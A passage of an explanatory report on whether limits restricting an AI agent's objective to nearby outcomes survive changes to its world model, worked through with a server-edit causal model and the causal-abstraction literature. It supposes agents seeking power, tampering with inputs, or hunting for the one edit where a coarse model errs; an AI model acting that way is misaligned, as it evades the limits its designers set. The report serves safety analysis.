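# Do measures of remoteness survive when an AI agent's world model is made coarser, finer or replaced?

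## What a remoteness limit is and why it depends on the world model

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions to bring about outcomes, and its objective is the rule it uses to rank those outcomes. A remoteness limit restricts this objective. The designer chooses a measure of how far each outcome is from the agent, sets a threshold, and gives no weight to outcomes beyond it. Under such a limit, an agent that maintains a web server might have reason to keep the server's settings correct but no reason to influence next year's sales.

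The distances come from the agent's world model, the description of its surroundings that it uses to predict what its actions will do. This model changes when the agent learns more about how its surroundings work, switches to a rougher model to save computation, or gets an entirely new one when its developers upgrade it. The same limit may then mean something different, even though nobody has changed the objective. No paper seems to address this problem directly. Most of the parts of an answer come from the theory of causal models and the philosophy of causation, where people developed them for other purposes.

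### Why confine an objective to near outcomes

The usual reason for a remoteness limit starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals make the same intermediate things useful, such as money or computing capacity. Carlsmith, in the second essay of a 2025 series called *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, lists the conditions an AI would have to meet for this idea to predict dangerous power-seeking. One is that the AI cares about outcomes far enough ahead that it has time to gain power and use it. An AI with a coding task due in ten minutes might in principle benefit from breaking into extra computers, but it may not have time. How short the horizon must be depends on how fast the AI can gain and use power, which suggests that no fixed number of minutes stays safe as systems improve.

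*Locality of goals* (Shimi, 2020), a post on an AI-safety forum, extends the idea from time to distance in general. A system whose goal concerns only its own input may tamper with that input. One whose goal concerns the outside world may seek resources, or destroy things that its goal doesn't cover. A comment under the post suggests that distance matters because things far away from some part of the world, X, respond only to a summary of it, f(X). Any goal about those distant things therefore becomes a goal about controlling f(X). For example, a website's server affects both customer numbers and the share price through the same few properties, the speed and reliability of its pages. Someone who wants to raise either one has a reason to control those properties and whatever determines them.

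A designer can also set the threshold too low. A summary for the Alignment Newsletter, posted under *Locality of goals*, puts tampering at one end of the scale and resource acquisition at the other. Limiting an objective to the agent's own sensors therefore replaces the danger of resource acquisition with the danger of tampering.

It is hard to say how much danger a remoteness limit removes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) assumes that AI systems will learn some "broadly-scoped goals" as they become more capable, meaning goals that reach over long periods, large scales or unfamiliar situations. If so, a limit would work against the tendency of training. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) is more sceptical of the threat. He formalises the claim that power is useful for most goals and finds some truth in it, but doubts that it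 predicts much, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they bring. On that view, a remoteness limit removes a motive whose strength nobody can state in advance. Removing it may well be worthwhile, but the uncertainty is a reason to examine the limit's drawbacks closely.

A remoteness limit can make an agent less useful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers training that ignores outcomes beyond a set time, and warns that a naive version might produce agents incapable of long-term planning. Carlsmith thinks many useful tasks are short, but names some that are not, like helping a company grow over five years. The limit also removes the agent's reason to prevent remote harms, along with its reason to pursue remote gains. An agent that gives no weight to next year's sales will not do anything drastic to raise them, but it also will not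 try to stop them from falling.

Some related proposals restrict how an agent reasons or what it can do, rather than its objective. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* aims for myopia, the property of not planning ahead or thinking far about the consequences of one's actions. Mateusz, in *Bounded AI might be viable*, wants to confine a system's large effects to a chosen domain, with tighter bounds outside it. A remoteness limit excludes distant effects from the objective, but the agent may still foresee and cause them.

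This leaves a gap, which Martín Soto raised in a comment on *Optimization at a Distance* (johnswentworth, 2022), a post about what it means for an agent to steer things far from itself. He guessed that an agent that cares only about things close by would nearly always have to steer distant things to keep the close ones as it wants them. For example, an agent that cares only about the contents of one file still has a reason to deal with someone on another continent who has permission to change that file. The reply was that an agent with no concern for distant things, even as means, is mostly not worth worrying about. That is fair, but Soto's agent does care about distant things as means. A remoteness limit therefore removes some of an agent's reasons to affect distant things, but not all of them.

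### A causal model of a small accident

Suppose a maintenance agent edits a configuration file on a server. The change makes a service restart, the restart slows a web page, and a customer gives up and leaves. A causal model of this episode is a set of variables with equations that say how each depends on the others. Five variables will do, each taking the value 1 if the thing happens and 0 if it doesn't:

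- A: the agent sends the edit
- F: the file changes
- R: the service restarts
- S: the page slows
- L: the customer leaves

The first three equations are simply F = A, R = F and S = R. Whether the customer leaves depends on S and on the customer's patience. Suppose that of every 100 customers, 2 leave whatever happens, 3 leave only if the page is slow, and 95 stay regardless. These numbers are invented, but slow pages do put people off. Google's *Speed Matters* reports experiments in which delaying the search results page by 100 to 400 milliseconds cut searches per user by 0.2% to 0.6%. That is a smaller effect than the invented one, and it is a change in use rather than in departures.

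To draw the model, one puts an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation mentions it. Leaving patience off the picture gives a chain:

A → F → R → S → L

An arrow means direct causation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains roughly as influence that does not pass through any other variable in the model. A directed path is a series of arrows that all point the same way.

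The model is causal, and more than a table of correlations, because of how it treats interventions. Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside and leaving every other equation unchanged. The encyclopedia's example is a gas grill, where the flame normally depends on the gas and the igniter. Someone who pours in kerosene and lights it with a match sets the flame regardless of either. In the server example, an engineer might block the restart by hand, which replaces R = F with R = 0. The page then stays fast whatever the agent has done to the file, and the file is unaffected because the consequences of an intervention run only forwards along the arrows. Interventions are usually written with "do", so Pr(L = 1 | do(A = 1)) is the probability that the customer leaves if an intervention makes the edit happen. Here it is 5 in 100, compared with 2 in 100 for do(A = 0).

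### Four measures of remoteness

**Path length** is the number of arrows on the shortest directed path from the agent's action to the outcome. For the departing customer it is 4.

**Counterfactual dependence** is a yes-or-no measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives David Lewis's definition, which is that one actual event depends on another if the first would not have occurred had the second not occurred. For the customer, this means setting A to 0 and checking whether L changes. With the edit in place, 5 customers in 100 leave. Three of those departures depend on the edit, and the other two would have happened anyway. Since an observer usually can't tell which kind a given departure is, Lewis also has a version for chancy cases, in which the event depends on the action if its chance would have been *much less* without the action.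 The definition doesn't settle whether 2% is much less than 5%. A limit built on this measure counts only outcomes that depend on the agent's action. It is known to miss cases where a backup would have produced the outcome anyway, such as when a scheduled job restarts the service every night with or without the edit.

**Effect size** is how much an intervention changes the value or the probability of an outcome. The simplest version for yes-or-no variables is the average causal effect, which Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, write as a difference between two interventions:

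ACE(A → L) = Pr(L = 1 | do(A = 1)) − Pr(L = 1 | do(A = 0)) = 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03

The smaller the effect on an outcome, the more remote the outcome is, so the threshold here is a minimum. For a quantity such as loading time, the effect is the difference between two averages, which ignores any change in the spread around the average. Janzing and colleagues prefer to cut an arrow in the causal graph and measure how much the probabilities of the whole system change.

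**Spatial or network distance** comes from a map and doesn't require arrows. One can measure it in kilometres or in hops, where a hop is one relay of a message from one machine to the next. Say the file is on the agent's own machine, the service runs on the machine beside it, and the customer's laptop is 12 hops away.

| Outcome | Path length | Depends on the edit? | Effect size | Network distance |
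|---|---|---|---|---|
| File changes | 1 | yes | 1.00 | 0 hops |
| Service restarts | 2 | yes | 1.00 | 1 hop |
| Page slows (timed at the server) | 3 | yes | 1.00 | 1 hop |
| Customer leaves | 4 | for 3 of the 5 who leave | 0.03 | 12 hops |

All four measures happen to rank the customer as most remote, but they space the outcomes differently. Path length increases by one at each stage, while effect size and network distance barely change across the first three outcomes and then change sharply. The choice of measure would also affect what a limit excludes. A limit of "at most three arrows" leaves the customer out of the objective, while "an effect of at least 0.01" keeps the customer in.

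### Shimi's locality of goals

These measures give a distance to each outcome, whereas Shimi proposed a single number for a whole goal. The proposal starts with a model of the world that contains the system, perhaps a causal graph. The locality of a goal is inversely proportional to the radius of the smallest ball, centred on the system, that suffices to check whether the system has met the goal. "My sensor reads 23" is about as local as a goal can be. Keeping the room at 23 °C is less local, and ridding the world of deaths from cancer is much less local still. If the model includes time, the radius also covers how far ahead one must look, so a robot that wants to maximise its twitching over the next two seconds has a slightly less local goal than one concerned with the next second. Shimi took the intuition from distributed computing, where locality measures how far through a network a machine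 must look to work out its own answer. Shimi called the post a first exploration, far from a formalisation.

In the server example, with distance measured in arrows, the goal "this customer stays" has a radius of about 4, but the goal "the page stays fast" has a radius of zero. The equations make S equal to A, so anyone who knows them can tell from the agent's action whether the page stays fast. One of the comments raises a related objection, that a system can check most goals by consulting its own memory. As worded, then, the ball measures the distance to the *evidence*, whereas a remoteness limit should depend on the distance to the outcome. The two distances are the same only when nothing closer to the agent reveals the outcome.

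The same commenter also objected that the radius may have no upper bound, because the distance one has to look depends on what happens. Even a seemingly local goal, such as keeping a room above 23 degrees, would require looking very far if somebody moved the room across the continent, or cut it into four and sent each piece to a different galaxy. If the measure counts the worst case, nearly every goal about the outside world has a locality of zero, so the measure can't distinguish between them. The commenter suggests fixing a level of certainty and measuring how far the system must look to reach it. Counting only likely cases in this way would make the measure useful again, but it would then depend on the probabilities in somebody's model.

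A single radius also conflates how far away the things an agent cares about are with how much space they cover. Caring about an entire galaxy gets the same score as caring about one vase on its far side. These goals have very different implications for safety, because the first gives the agent a reason to control everything in the galaxy, while the second gives it a reason to control only the vase and a route to it. The commenter proposed covering the relevant places with small balls and adding up their radii, but this measures extent and ignores distance, so a designer who wants to limit both will need two numbers.

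Remoteness also depends on whose model is used to measure it. Suppose people can see that a system has reached its goal by inspecting memory 30 centimetres from it, but the system itself has to check a memory location 200 miles away. The commenter thought the 200 miles should count, because the system will exert influence over that distance. This means finding the location in the system's model and then measuring its distance in a human model. That is sensible for someone auditing an agent from outside, but an agent that applies the limit to its own choices has only its own model to measure with, unless its designers have built in another way to measure distance.

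A limit that only inspects which variables an objective mentions has a further weakness. As johnswentworth pointed out to Shimi, one can rewrite any goal u about a distant variable X as a goal about the action itself:

u′(A) = E[u(X) | do(A)]

where E stands for the average to expect. If a customer who stays is worth 100 points, making the edit is worth 95 on average and leaving the file alone is worth 98. An objective that simply awards those points to the two actions mentions nothing beyond the agent's own conduct, and it ranks the actions just as the goal about customers does. johnswentworth did not think this sank the idea of distant goals, since plenty of nearby goals match no distant one. For a remoteness limit, though, the trouble is that every distant goal matches a nearby one. The match does hold only within a given model. If customers grow more patient, the 95 and the 98 are out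 of date, and the two objectives part company.

### Coarser, finer and different models

This report considers three ways a world model can change. *Coarsening* moves to a model of the same system with fewer variables, or with fewer values for them, as when a loading time in milliseconds becomes "fast or slow". *Refinement* is the reverse. *Replacement* moves to a model that is neither a summary of the old one nor a more detailed version of it. For example, if the operators swap the long-running service for thousands of short-lived programs that start on request, the agent's new model of the site might have no variable for a restart. In the worst case, the agent's goal uses a term that the new model lacks, which is called an ontological crisis.

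Coarsening is enough to cause trouble. Leave out the file, the restart and the page, and the five-variable chain shrinks to this:

A → L

The short model gives the same probabilities as the long one, 5 in 100 with the edit and 2 in 100 without, but it can't be used to work out what would happen if an engineer blocked the restart. (There are formal tests of whether one model is a proper summary of another.) The customer's departure is one step from the agent's action in the short model and four steps from it in the long one.

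Neither count is a mistake, because directness is relative to a set of variables, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Adding a variable that carries a direct cause's influence makes that cause indirect. Janzing and colleagues likewise note that anyone who describes nature with a causal graph must first decide how detailed to make it. johnswentworth calls two parts of a graph far apart when many layers lie between them, but says there are usually many ways to draw the layers.

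The difference can reverse a decision. Suppose the agent gains 1 point for making the edit and loses 100 if the customer leaves, and its objective counts only outcomes within two arrows of the edit. In the short model, the customer's departure counts. The edit earns 1 point but raises the expected loss from 2 points to 5, so the agent leaves the file alone. If the agent then learns about the file, the restart and the page, the departure is four arrows from the edit and no longer counts. The agent now makes the edit for the 1 point, although it has learned nothing new about how likely the customer is to leave.

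Conversely, an agent that starts with the long model gives no weight to the customer, who is 12 hops away. If it then drops the middle variables to save computation, the customer comes within the limit, and the agent starts giving weight to people its designers meant to exclude.

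## Testing whether one model is an abstraction of the other

The short and long models of the server put the customer at different distances from the agent, but both predict the same rate of customers leaving. If the predicted rates differed, a change in distance might only mean that the agent's old model was wrong. The problem for measures of remoteness is clearer when both models are right about the same system and differ only in detail. The theory of causal abstraction offers tests for whether two models are related in this way.

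### The procedure

To test a coarse model against a fine one:

1. List the variables of each model. For the server, the fine model has A, F, R, S and L (edit, file, restart, slow page, customer leaves), and the coarse one has only A and L.
2. List the allowed interventions, meaning those that the comparison has to cover. To begin with, these are setting A to 0, setting A to 1, and doing nothing.
3. Write down a map from fine states to coarse states, usually called τ (tau). Here τ keeps the values of A and L and discards the rest.
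4. Write down a map from fine interventions to coarse ones, usually called ω (omega). Here do(A = 1) in the fine model becomes do(A = 1) in the coarse one, and doing nothing stays doing nothing.
5. For each allowed intervention, work out the coarse result by two routes. The fine route intervenes in the fine model and then summarises the result with τ. The coarse route translates the intervention with ω and then runs the coarse model. The two results should match.

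Both routes predict that 5 in 100 customers leave under do(A = 1) and 2 in 100 under do(A = 0), so the short model passes.

Now suppose the list also includes the engineer who can block the restart. If the agent sends the edit and the engineer blocks the restart, the fine route ends with the edit sent and 2 customers in 100 leaving. No setting of A and L in the short model gives that result. Setting only A to 1 makes 5 in 100 leave, and setting L as well makes either everybody or nobody leave. The short model now fails the test, although only the list has changed.

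The test's result therefore depends on the list of interventions as well as on the models. A new tool gives an AI agent new interventions, so the test has to be run again. For example, two models that matched while the agent could only edit a file may stop matching once it can restart services.

The fourth step can be hard when nobody designed the fine model for people to read. *But where do the variables of my causal model come from*, a post on the Alignment Forum, raises the problem of which weights to edit in a neural network to find out what would happen if a high-level variable had been different. The post describes the next definition as a fairly satisfying answer.

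### Exact transformations

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, turned this procedure into a definition. Write P_fine(i) for the probabilities of the fine model's states under an intervention i, and τ(P_fine(i)) for the probabilities of coarse states that result from applying τ. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the fine one if some map ω satisfies, for every allowed i,

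τ(P_fine(i)) = P_coarse(ω(i))

and meets two further conditions. Every allowed coarse intervention must be the translation of at least one fine intervention, so that nobody plans with a coarse intervention that has no counterpart in the finer description. And ω must preserve order: if one fine intervention does everything another does and more, its translation must also include everything in the other's translation.

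The condition about order prevents compatible actions from being mistaken for conflicting ones. Suppose a fine model has two variables, X₁ and X₂, the coarse model has only their sum, and X₁ is always 1 unless somebody changes it. Setting X₂ to 0 makes the sum 1, and setting X₁ to 0 as well makes the sum 0. The second action builds on the first in the fine model, but in the coarse model, setting the sum to 0 contradicts having set it to 1. A person planning with the coarse model would therefore think that the two actions conflict, even though the probabilities can match on both routes.

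Rubenstein and colleagues proved that several common simplifications are exact. One can drop variables that affect nothing else in the model. In a model without loops, one can also drop variables that no allowed intervention touches, as the short server model does. In a linear model, one can replace a group of causes and a group of effects with their averages, provided each cause has the same total effect. For example, the average load on ten machines can replace the ten separate loads only if a unit of extra load adds the same total delay whichever machine receives it. Exact transformations can also be chained, so an agent that coarsens its model in stages needs to test only each stage. But all these results hold for particular lists of interventions, and adding interventions to a list can make a simplification inexact.

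Total cholesterol is their example of a bad summary. Researchers once treated it as a cause of heart disease, but experiments with diets had conflicting results. The current consensus is that one kind of cholesterol, LDL, raises the risk and another, HDL, lowers it. Two diets can therefore raise total cholesterol equally and have opposite effects on the risk of heart disease.

Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, give probabilities for a simplified version in which each kind of cholesterol is either high (1) or low (0). The probability of heart disease is 0.9 with high LDL and low HDL, and 0.1 with the levels reversed. The total is 1 in both cases, so no model that uses only the total can give a single correct probability of heart disease when the total is set to 1. The difference between LDL and HDL does work as a coarse variable, because it merges only the cases where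 both are high or both are low, and these carry the same risk in the toy model. The general rule, which they call the abstract invariance condition, is that fine states with the same coarse description must have the same effects when those effects are described in coarse terms.

### Ninety-nine voters

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) illustrates the choice of interventions with a voting example. The fine model has 99 voters, who each vote for or against a proposition. It also includes two adverts that the campaign may run and the total number of votes in favour. The voters fall into three groups of 33, such as older wealthy people, "soccer moms" and young singles, and members of the same group respond to the adverts with the same probabilities. The coarse model keeps the adverts, replaces the individual votes with three group totals, G₁, G₂ and G₃, and records only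 which side won instead of the overall total.

We can intervene only on the adverts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that running just the first advert gives voters in the three groups chances of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 of voting in favour, independently of one another. On the fine route, we work out all 99 votes and add them up by group, which gives average totals of 19.8, 16.5 and 13.2. These add up to 49.5, and the proposition, which needs 50 votes, passes exactly half the time. The coarse route goes straight from the adverts to the group totals. If the coarse model gives each total the right probabilities, the two routes agree about the totals and about whether the proposition passes.

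The next intervention makes voter 3 vote in favour. G₁ can then be any number from 1 to 33, so only 0 is ruled out. A coarse intervention can fix G₁ at one number or leave it alone, but it can't express "anything except 0". Translating the intervention as "do nothing" is also wrong, because it raises the average of G₁ from 19.8 to 20.2 and makes the proposition slightly more likely to pass. The single-voter intervention therefore has no correct translation, and the list has to leave it out.

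Interventions on a whole group can be translated. If someone sets all 33 votes in the first group so that 20 are in favour, this translates to setting G₁ to 20. All 573,166,440 ways of choosing the 20 voters have the same effect on the result.

Leaving out individual voters does no harm if the campaign can only buy adverts, but it would be a serious omission for an AI agent that can write to voter 3 personally. The coarse model has no variable for voter 3's vote, so we can't use it to compute how remote that vote is from the agent.

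### From exact transformations to constructive abstraction

Beckers and Halpern argue that the definition of an exact transformation is too permissive. They give a series of stricter definitions, each ruling out a counterexample to an earlier one.

In the simplest counterexample, two unrelated models are exact transformations of each other. Each model allows no intervention except doing nothing, and each is certain to be in one particular state. A map in each direction sends every state of one model to the other's certain state. The example depends on conveniently chosen probabilities, so a *uniform transformation* has to work for every probability distribution over the fine model's background conditions, which are the factors the model takes as given, such as a customer's patience.

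That still allows a pair of models with the same two yes-or-no variables, where X₂ copies X₁ in one model and the two variables are independent in the other. Suppose people can set X₁ in the copying model, but in the independent model they can only set both variables at once to the same value. The models then agree under every allowed intervention, and each is a uniform transformation of the other. But counting arrows gives very different results, because X₂ is one arrow from X₁ in the copying model and no path joins them in the independent one.

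The problem comes from ω, which turns "set X₁ to 1" into "set both to 1" even though τ leaves every state unchanged. Beckers and Halpern therefore let τ determine ω. A fine intervention has a coarse translation only if τ maps the fine states compatible with the intervention onto exactly the coarse states compatible with the translation. This rule excludes interventions on voter 3 and allows interventions on whole groups. They also require τ to reach every coarse state, because otherwise the supposedly coarse model could contain extra variables that correspond to nothing in the fine one. A coarse model that meets these conditions is a *τ-abstraction*.

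A modeller can still pass this test by allowing only a few interventions. A *strong abstraction* has to cover every intervention on the fine model that τ can translate, and the translations have to include every possible intervention on the coarse model. For example, a fine model might record an object's velocity, height and mass, while the coarse model records only its kinetic and potential energy. Setting only the mass leaves every combination of energies possible, since the velocity and height could be anything, so the rule translates it as "do nothing". But doubling the mass of an object with a given velocity and height doubles both energies. The energy model is therefore not a strong abstraction, although it is a τ-abstraction if people only ever set all three quantities together.

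*Constructive abstraction* also requires that the fine variables divide into separate groups, one for each coarse variable, and that each coarse variable depend only on its own group. A leftover group may hold variables that the coarse model drops. The voting example meets this condition, but the energy example would not, because both energies depend on the mass.

Applied literally, the strong and constructive definitions also reject the short server model. Blocking the restart leaves every combination of A and L formally possible, so the rule translates it as "do nothing", even though it changes who leaves. Later definitions are more lenient. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) defines constructive abstraction through interventions on whole groups of variables, and Xia and Bareinboim also compare only such interventions. These don't include interventions on dropped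 variables, so the short model passes. From here on, "constructive" has this lenient sense.

Lorenz and Tull observe that there is no consensus on which definition suits which situation. For a remoteness limit, it seems reasonable to use the lenient version when nobody can change the dropped variables. If an engineer, or the agent itself, can block a restart, the stricter version gives a useful warning.

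### Observations, interventions and counterfactuals

Two models can also agree about some kinds of question and disagree about others. Xia and Bareinboim distinguish three levels of agreement. Models agree at the observational level if they give the same probabilities for what people will see when nobody intervenes, and at the interventional level if they give the same probabilities for what happens after an intervention. Agreement at the counterfactual level also covers what would have happened in a particular case if somebody had acted differently.

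Their example is a cancer drug that comes in two doses. Half the patients are wealthy, and they are more likely to take both doses. The drug works only for wealthy patients. About 85.3% of the patients who take both doses recover, but only 50% would recover if everybody had to take both. One coarse model merges the two doses into a single variable, "treated", and drops wealth, leaving only treatment and recovery. When fitted to the records, it gives the right recovery rate for patients who chose the treatment, but it also gives 85.3% for patients who are made to take it, when the correct rate is 50%. A better coarse model has the same two variables but keeps wealth as a background condition, and it gives the correct 50%.

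This failure is normal. Xia and Bareinboim show that agreement at a lower level almost never carries over to a higher one without further assumptions about the causes. An agent might learn a coarse model from server logs that matches the logs perfectly but is still wrong about the effects of the agent's own edits, and so about how large those effects are.

Two models can also agree about every intervention but disagree about counterfactuals, which is harder to notice. In the original server model, 2 customers in 100 leave whatever happens and 3 leave only if the page is slow. In another model, 5 leave only if the page is slow, 2 leave only if it is *fast* (perhaps because they can't otherwise load the cancellation form), and 93 stay. In both models, 5 customers leave after the edit and 2 leave without it. No experiment on these customers could tell the models apart, because no customer sees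 both a slow page and a fast one. But 3 of the 5 departures after the edit depend on it in the original model, and all 5 do in the other.

Exact transformations don't rule out this kind of difference because they compare only probabilities under interventions. Rubenstein and colleagues left counterfactuals for later work. Beckers and Halpern's definitions, from uniform transformations onwards, match the two models separately for each background condition, which for the server means each type of customer. Xia and Bareinboim proved that full counterfactual agreement is equivalent to constructive abstraction, provided we can replace either model with another that has the same counterfactual probabilities.

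Full agreement is often unnecessary. Xia and Bareinboim also define agreement on a single chosen quantity, Q. To test it, one computes Q in the fine model, adding up over all the fine states that share the relevant coarse description, and checks whether the coarse model gives the same number. The coarse drug model fitted to records agrees with the fine model on the chance that a patient took both doses and recovered, but not on the chance that a patient would recover if made to take both.

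This is attractive for a remoteness limit because a designer can list the quantities the limit uses and check only those. A limit on the size of the edit's effect on the customer needs only the probability that the customer leaves if the edit is made and the probability if it isn't. But if the agent also uses its model to plan for a blocked restart, checking those two probabilities doesn't test whether the plan will work.

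### When the two routes nearly agree

Coarse models are rarely exact. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) uses the example of El Niño, a recurring warm state of the Pacific Ocean. The fine model has wind speeds and sea surface temperatures at many points on a grid. An earlier project had compressed these into one variable for wind and one for temperature, and one value of the temperature variable matched El Niño. The compressed model predicted the effects of wind on temperature well, but not perfectly. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) makes the more general point that when a program learns abstractions from data, everything it infers is approximate.

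The natural measure of error is the gap between the two routes. Beckers and colleagues first take the worst case:

error = max over i and u of d( τ(fine(u, i)), coarse(u′, ω(i)) )

Here i is an allowed intervention, u is a background condition of the fine model, u′ is its counterpart in the coarse model, and d is a distance between coarse states. One matches the background conditions to minimise the error. An error of zero means the coarse model is a τ-abstraction. The distance d compares predictions, so it does not measure remoteness, and the modeller has to choose it. For example, a modeller who cares whether customers leave but not how fast the page loads can give loading time no weight.

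The worst case can be unrealistic. One could in principle set a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. A coarse model with one variable for room temperature would then predict very poorly how people in the room would fare, but no ordinary heater works this way. Beckers and colleagues therefore offer less strict measures of error. One averages over background conditions but still takes the worst intervention. Another takes the probability that the error exceeds some tolerance. A third also averages over the different ways of carrying out a coarse intervention, weighted by how likely each is.

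Later papers measure the error differently. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) takes the largest error over all sets of coarse variables, separately for observations and interventions. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) uses a probability distribution over interventions. It proves that, under regularity conditions, the bound on a learned model's error shrinks in proportion to the quantity that training minimises.

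The choice between worst-case and average error matters a lot for an agent. Suppose there are 100 possible edits to the configuration file, and the coarse model predicts that 5% of customers will leave after any of them. This is right for 99 of the edits, but the other one breaks the login page and drives away 85%. The worst-case error is 0.80, while the average error is only 0.008 if all edits are equally likely. But agents don't pick edits at random. An agent that wants fewer customers on the server, perhaps to reduce load, has a reason to find the one edit for which the coarse model is wrong.

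This favours using worst-case error for remoteness limits, taken over a list of interventions that includes everything the agent can do but excludes freak cases like the half-frozen room. An average weighted by how often the agent makes each intervention would be less demanding, but those frequencies may change when its model or objective changes. If a limit is stated in terms of effect size, an error in the estimated effect can also put an outcome on the wrong side of it.

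Errors can grow when an agent coarsens a model that was already approximate. If a coarse model is an exact summary and someone then changes its predictions, the total error is at most the size of the largest change. If the approximation comes first, summarizing can magnify its error, so Beckers and colleagues multiply that error by a factor that depends on τ. For example, if a page counts as slow when it takes two seconds or more to load, an error of 0.02 seconds can make a fast page count as slow.

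### A trial on simulated systems

Few real systems have a coarse description that everyone accepts, so until recently it was hard to know which measures of error work in practice. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of ten simulated systems that have such a description. They include gas particles, with the gas laws as the coarse model; predators and prey, with the standard population equations; and a MOS 6502 processor simulated transistor by transistor. For each system, the researchers wrote the map from fine to coarse by hand and made deliberately wrong versions for comparison. They then tested more than thirty measures. A good measure, scaled from 0 to 1, should give at most 0.10 for a correct coarse model and at least 0.15 for a wrong one.

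Measures that compare only observations, or only inputs with outputs, did poorly. Measures based on causal abstraction were best at telling right versions from wrong ones. The researchers also ran six controlled experiments, each with a flaw that either cannot be seen in ordinary observations or appears only under particular interventions, and compared the right and wrong versions over 100 runs. Only their measure, the causal abstraction error, detected all six flaws. It averages the gap between the two routes over a sample of interventions, some of which disturb the variables that the coarse model has dropped. Without those disturbances, it missed two flaws, including a hidden common cause. Interchange intervention accuracy, an existing measure developed especially for neural networks, detected only two.

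As with the blocked restart, a coarse model may treat a dropped variable as irrelevant. We can test whether it is irrelevant by changing it and seeing whether anything happens.

For most systems, the test also needed only about 30 sampled interventions to tell a wrong coarse model from a right one, though the gas needed more. Rare errors take more interventions to find. In one experiment, the fine models were small neural networks that rank the items in a sequence, and the wrong coarse model made a mistake only when the first item was the smallest, which happens once in ℓ cases for a sequence of length ℓ. The number of interventions needed to detect the error 95% of the time grew in line with a prediction of about 2.5ℓ, and the researchers conclude that this number depends on how rare the error is, regardless of the network's size. For the server, where one edit in 100 is disastrous, 30 random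 edits would include that edit only about 26% of the time, and it would take about 300 to have a 95% chance of including it.

One reason for caution is that the team that designed the winning measure also designed the flaws it had to catch. All the coarse models were deterministic, so the benchmark doesn't test counterfactual agreement between models that both contain chance. Only two of the ten systems had dropped variables that could be disturbed, so most of the evidence for that part of the test comes from the controlled experiments. Méloux and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently contrived map from the fine model to the coarse one might pass. Finally, none of the simulations contained an agent looking for interventions where its model fails. Averaging over random interventions catches careless abstractions well, but it is only a weak guarantee against an agent that benefits from the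 remaining errors.

### Four grades of preservation

If the coarse model passes, we still need to define what it means for a remoteness measure to survive the change. The abstraction literature has no scale for this, so the four grades in the table are new. They compare an outcome's distance in the old model, d, with its distance in the new one, d′. In the example, distance is path length, and the agent drops the file and the restart from the long server model, which leaves A → S → L. The page goes from three arrows away to one, and the customer from four to two.

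| Grade | What it requires | Path length in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Same value | d′ equals d for every outcome | Fails |
| Same ordering | One outcome is nearer than another under d′ exactly when it is under d | Holds: the page is still nearer than the customer |
| Bounded change | d′ and d differ by at most B, a number known in advance | Holds if the designer knew that at most two variables would go |
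| Same side of a limit | An outcome is within the limit under d′ exactly when it is under d | Fails for limits of one, two or three arrows; holds for four or more |

It matters that the bound is known in advance, because any finite change is bounded once it has happened. A designer setting a limit needs to know how far distances might later move.

Keeping the same value guarantees the other three grades, but none of those three guarantees another. If only the ordering survives, some threshold in the new model still separates the same outcomes, but it may be a different number that somebody has to find. If no distance changes by more than a bound B, outcomes more than B away from the limit stay on the same side of it. With a limit of ten arrows and a B of two, outcomes at seven and thirteen stay on their original sides, while an outcome at nine or eleven might cross. A change of model could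 also alter the distances and their order yet leave every outcome on its original side. An agent with a hard limit would then give weight to the same outcomes as before, but the designer could no longer adjust the limit with any confidence.

For a yes-or-no measure like counterfactual dependence, keeping the same value is equivalent to staying on the same side of the limit. For effect size, "within the limit" means at or above the threshold.

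Before comparing distances, we must also choose how to assign a distance to a coarse variable, which may summarise many fine ones with different distances. If the agent merges a customer 3 hops away and another 12 hops away into "the customers", the group's distance could be 3, 12 or something in between. The map τ specifies which customers belong to the group, but not which distance to use.

### Why a passed test doesn't settle the distance

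None of the tests checks whether remoteness is preserved. The equation for an exact transformation equates probabilities and has no term for the number of arrows, hops or kilometres between a cause and its effect. The short and long server models satisfy it exactly, even though they differ in how remote the customer is.

Beckers and colleagues deliberately compared what models predict about interventions, and contrasted their approach with measures that compare graphs. One such measure counts the pairs of variables whose arrows differ between the two graphs. Another counts the pairs for which intervening on one variable has a different effect on the other. Both are called distances, but they measure how much two models differ, not how far an outcome is from an agent within either model.

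Stricter tests don't do much to ensure that paths keep their length. Lorenz and Tull propose a version of constructive abstraction that compares the individual mechanisms of the two models as well as their overall behaviour. But a single mechanism in the coarse model may still correspond to a whole diagram of mechanisms in the fine one, so one arrow can stand for a long chain. Schooltink and Zennaro check graphs separately from probabilities, for instance with cluster graphs, which join two groups of variables whenever an arrow runs from a member of one to a member of the other. Their graph check covers which variables may influence which, but doesn't require paths to keep their length.

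Each measure therefore needs its own check. An interventional test is most likely to guarantee that effect size survives, because effect size is computed from the probabilities the test compares. For counterfactual dependence, the two models must agree on counterfactuals, at least for the action and outcome in question. Network distance depends on a map that may be in neither causal model. Path length depends on the arrows, which a modeller can add or remove without changing any prediction about the outcomes that both models share.

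## Checking causal path length

Coarsening a model by leaving out or grouping variables normally shortens its causal paths, but coarsening it by recording a variable's values less precisely can lengthen them.

### Cluster graphs

*Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2024) builds a cluster graph by assigning every variable of a fine graph to a group and drawing an arrow from group G to group H if any member of G has an arrow to a member of H. The cluster graph must not contain a loop, which rules out some groupings. For example, if a long queue of requests triggers a restart, and the restart shortens the queue, the queue before and the queue after can't share a group, because arrows would run from that group to the restart and back.

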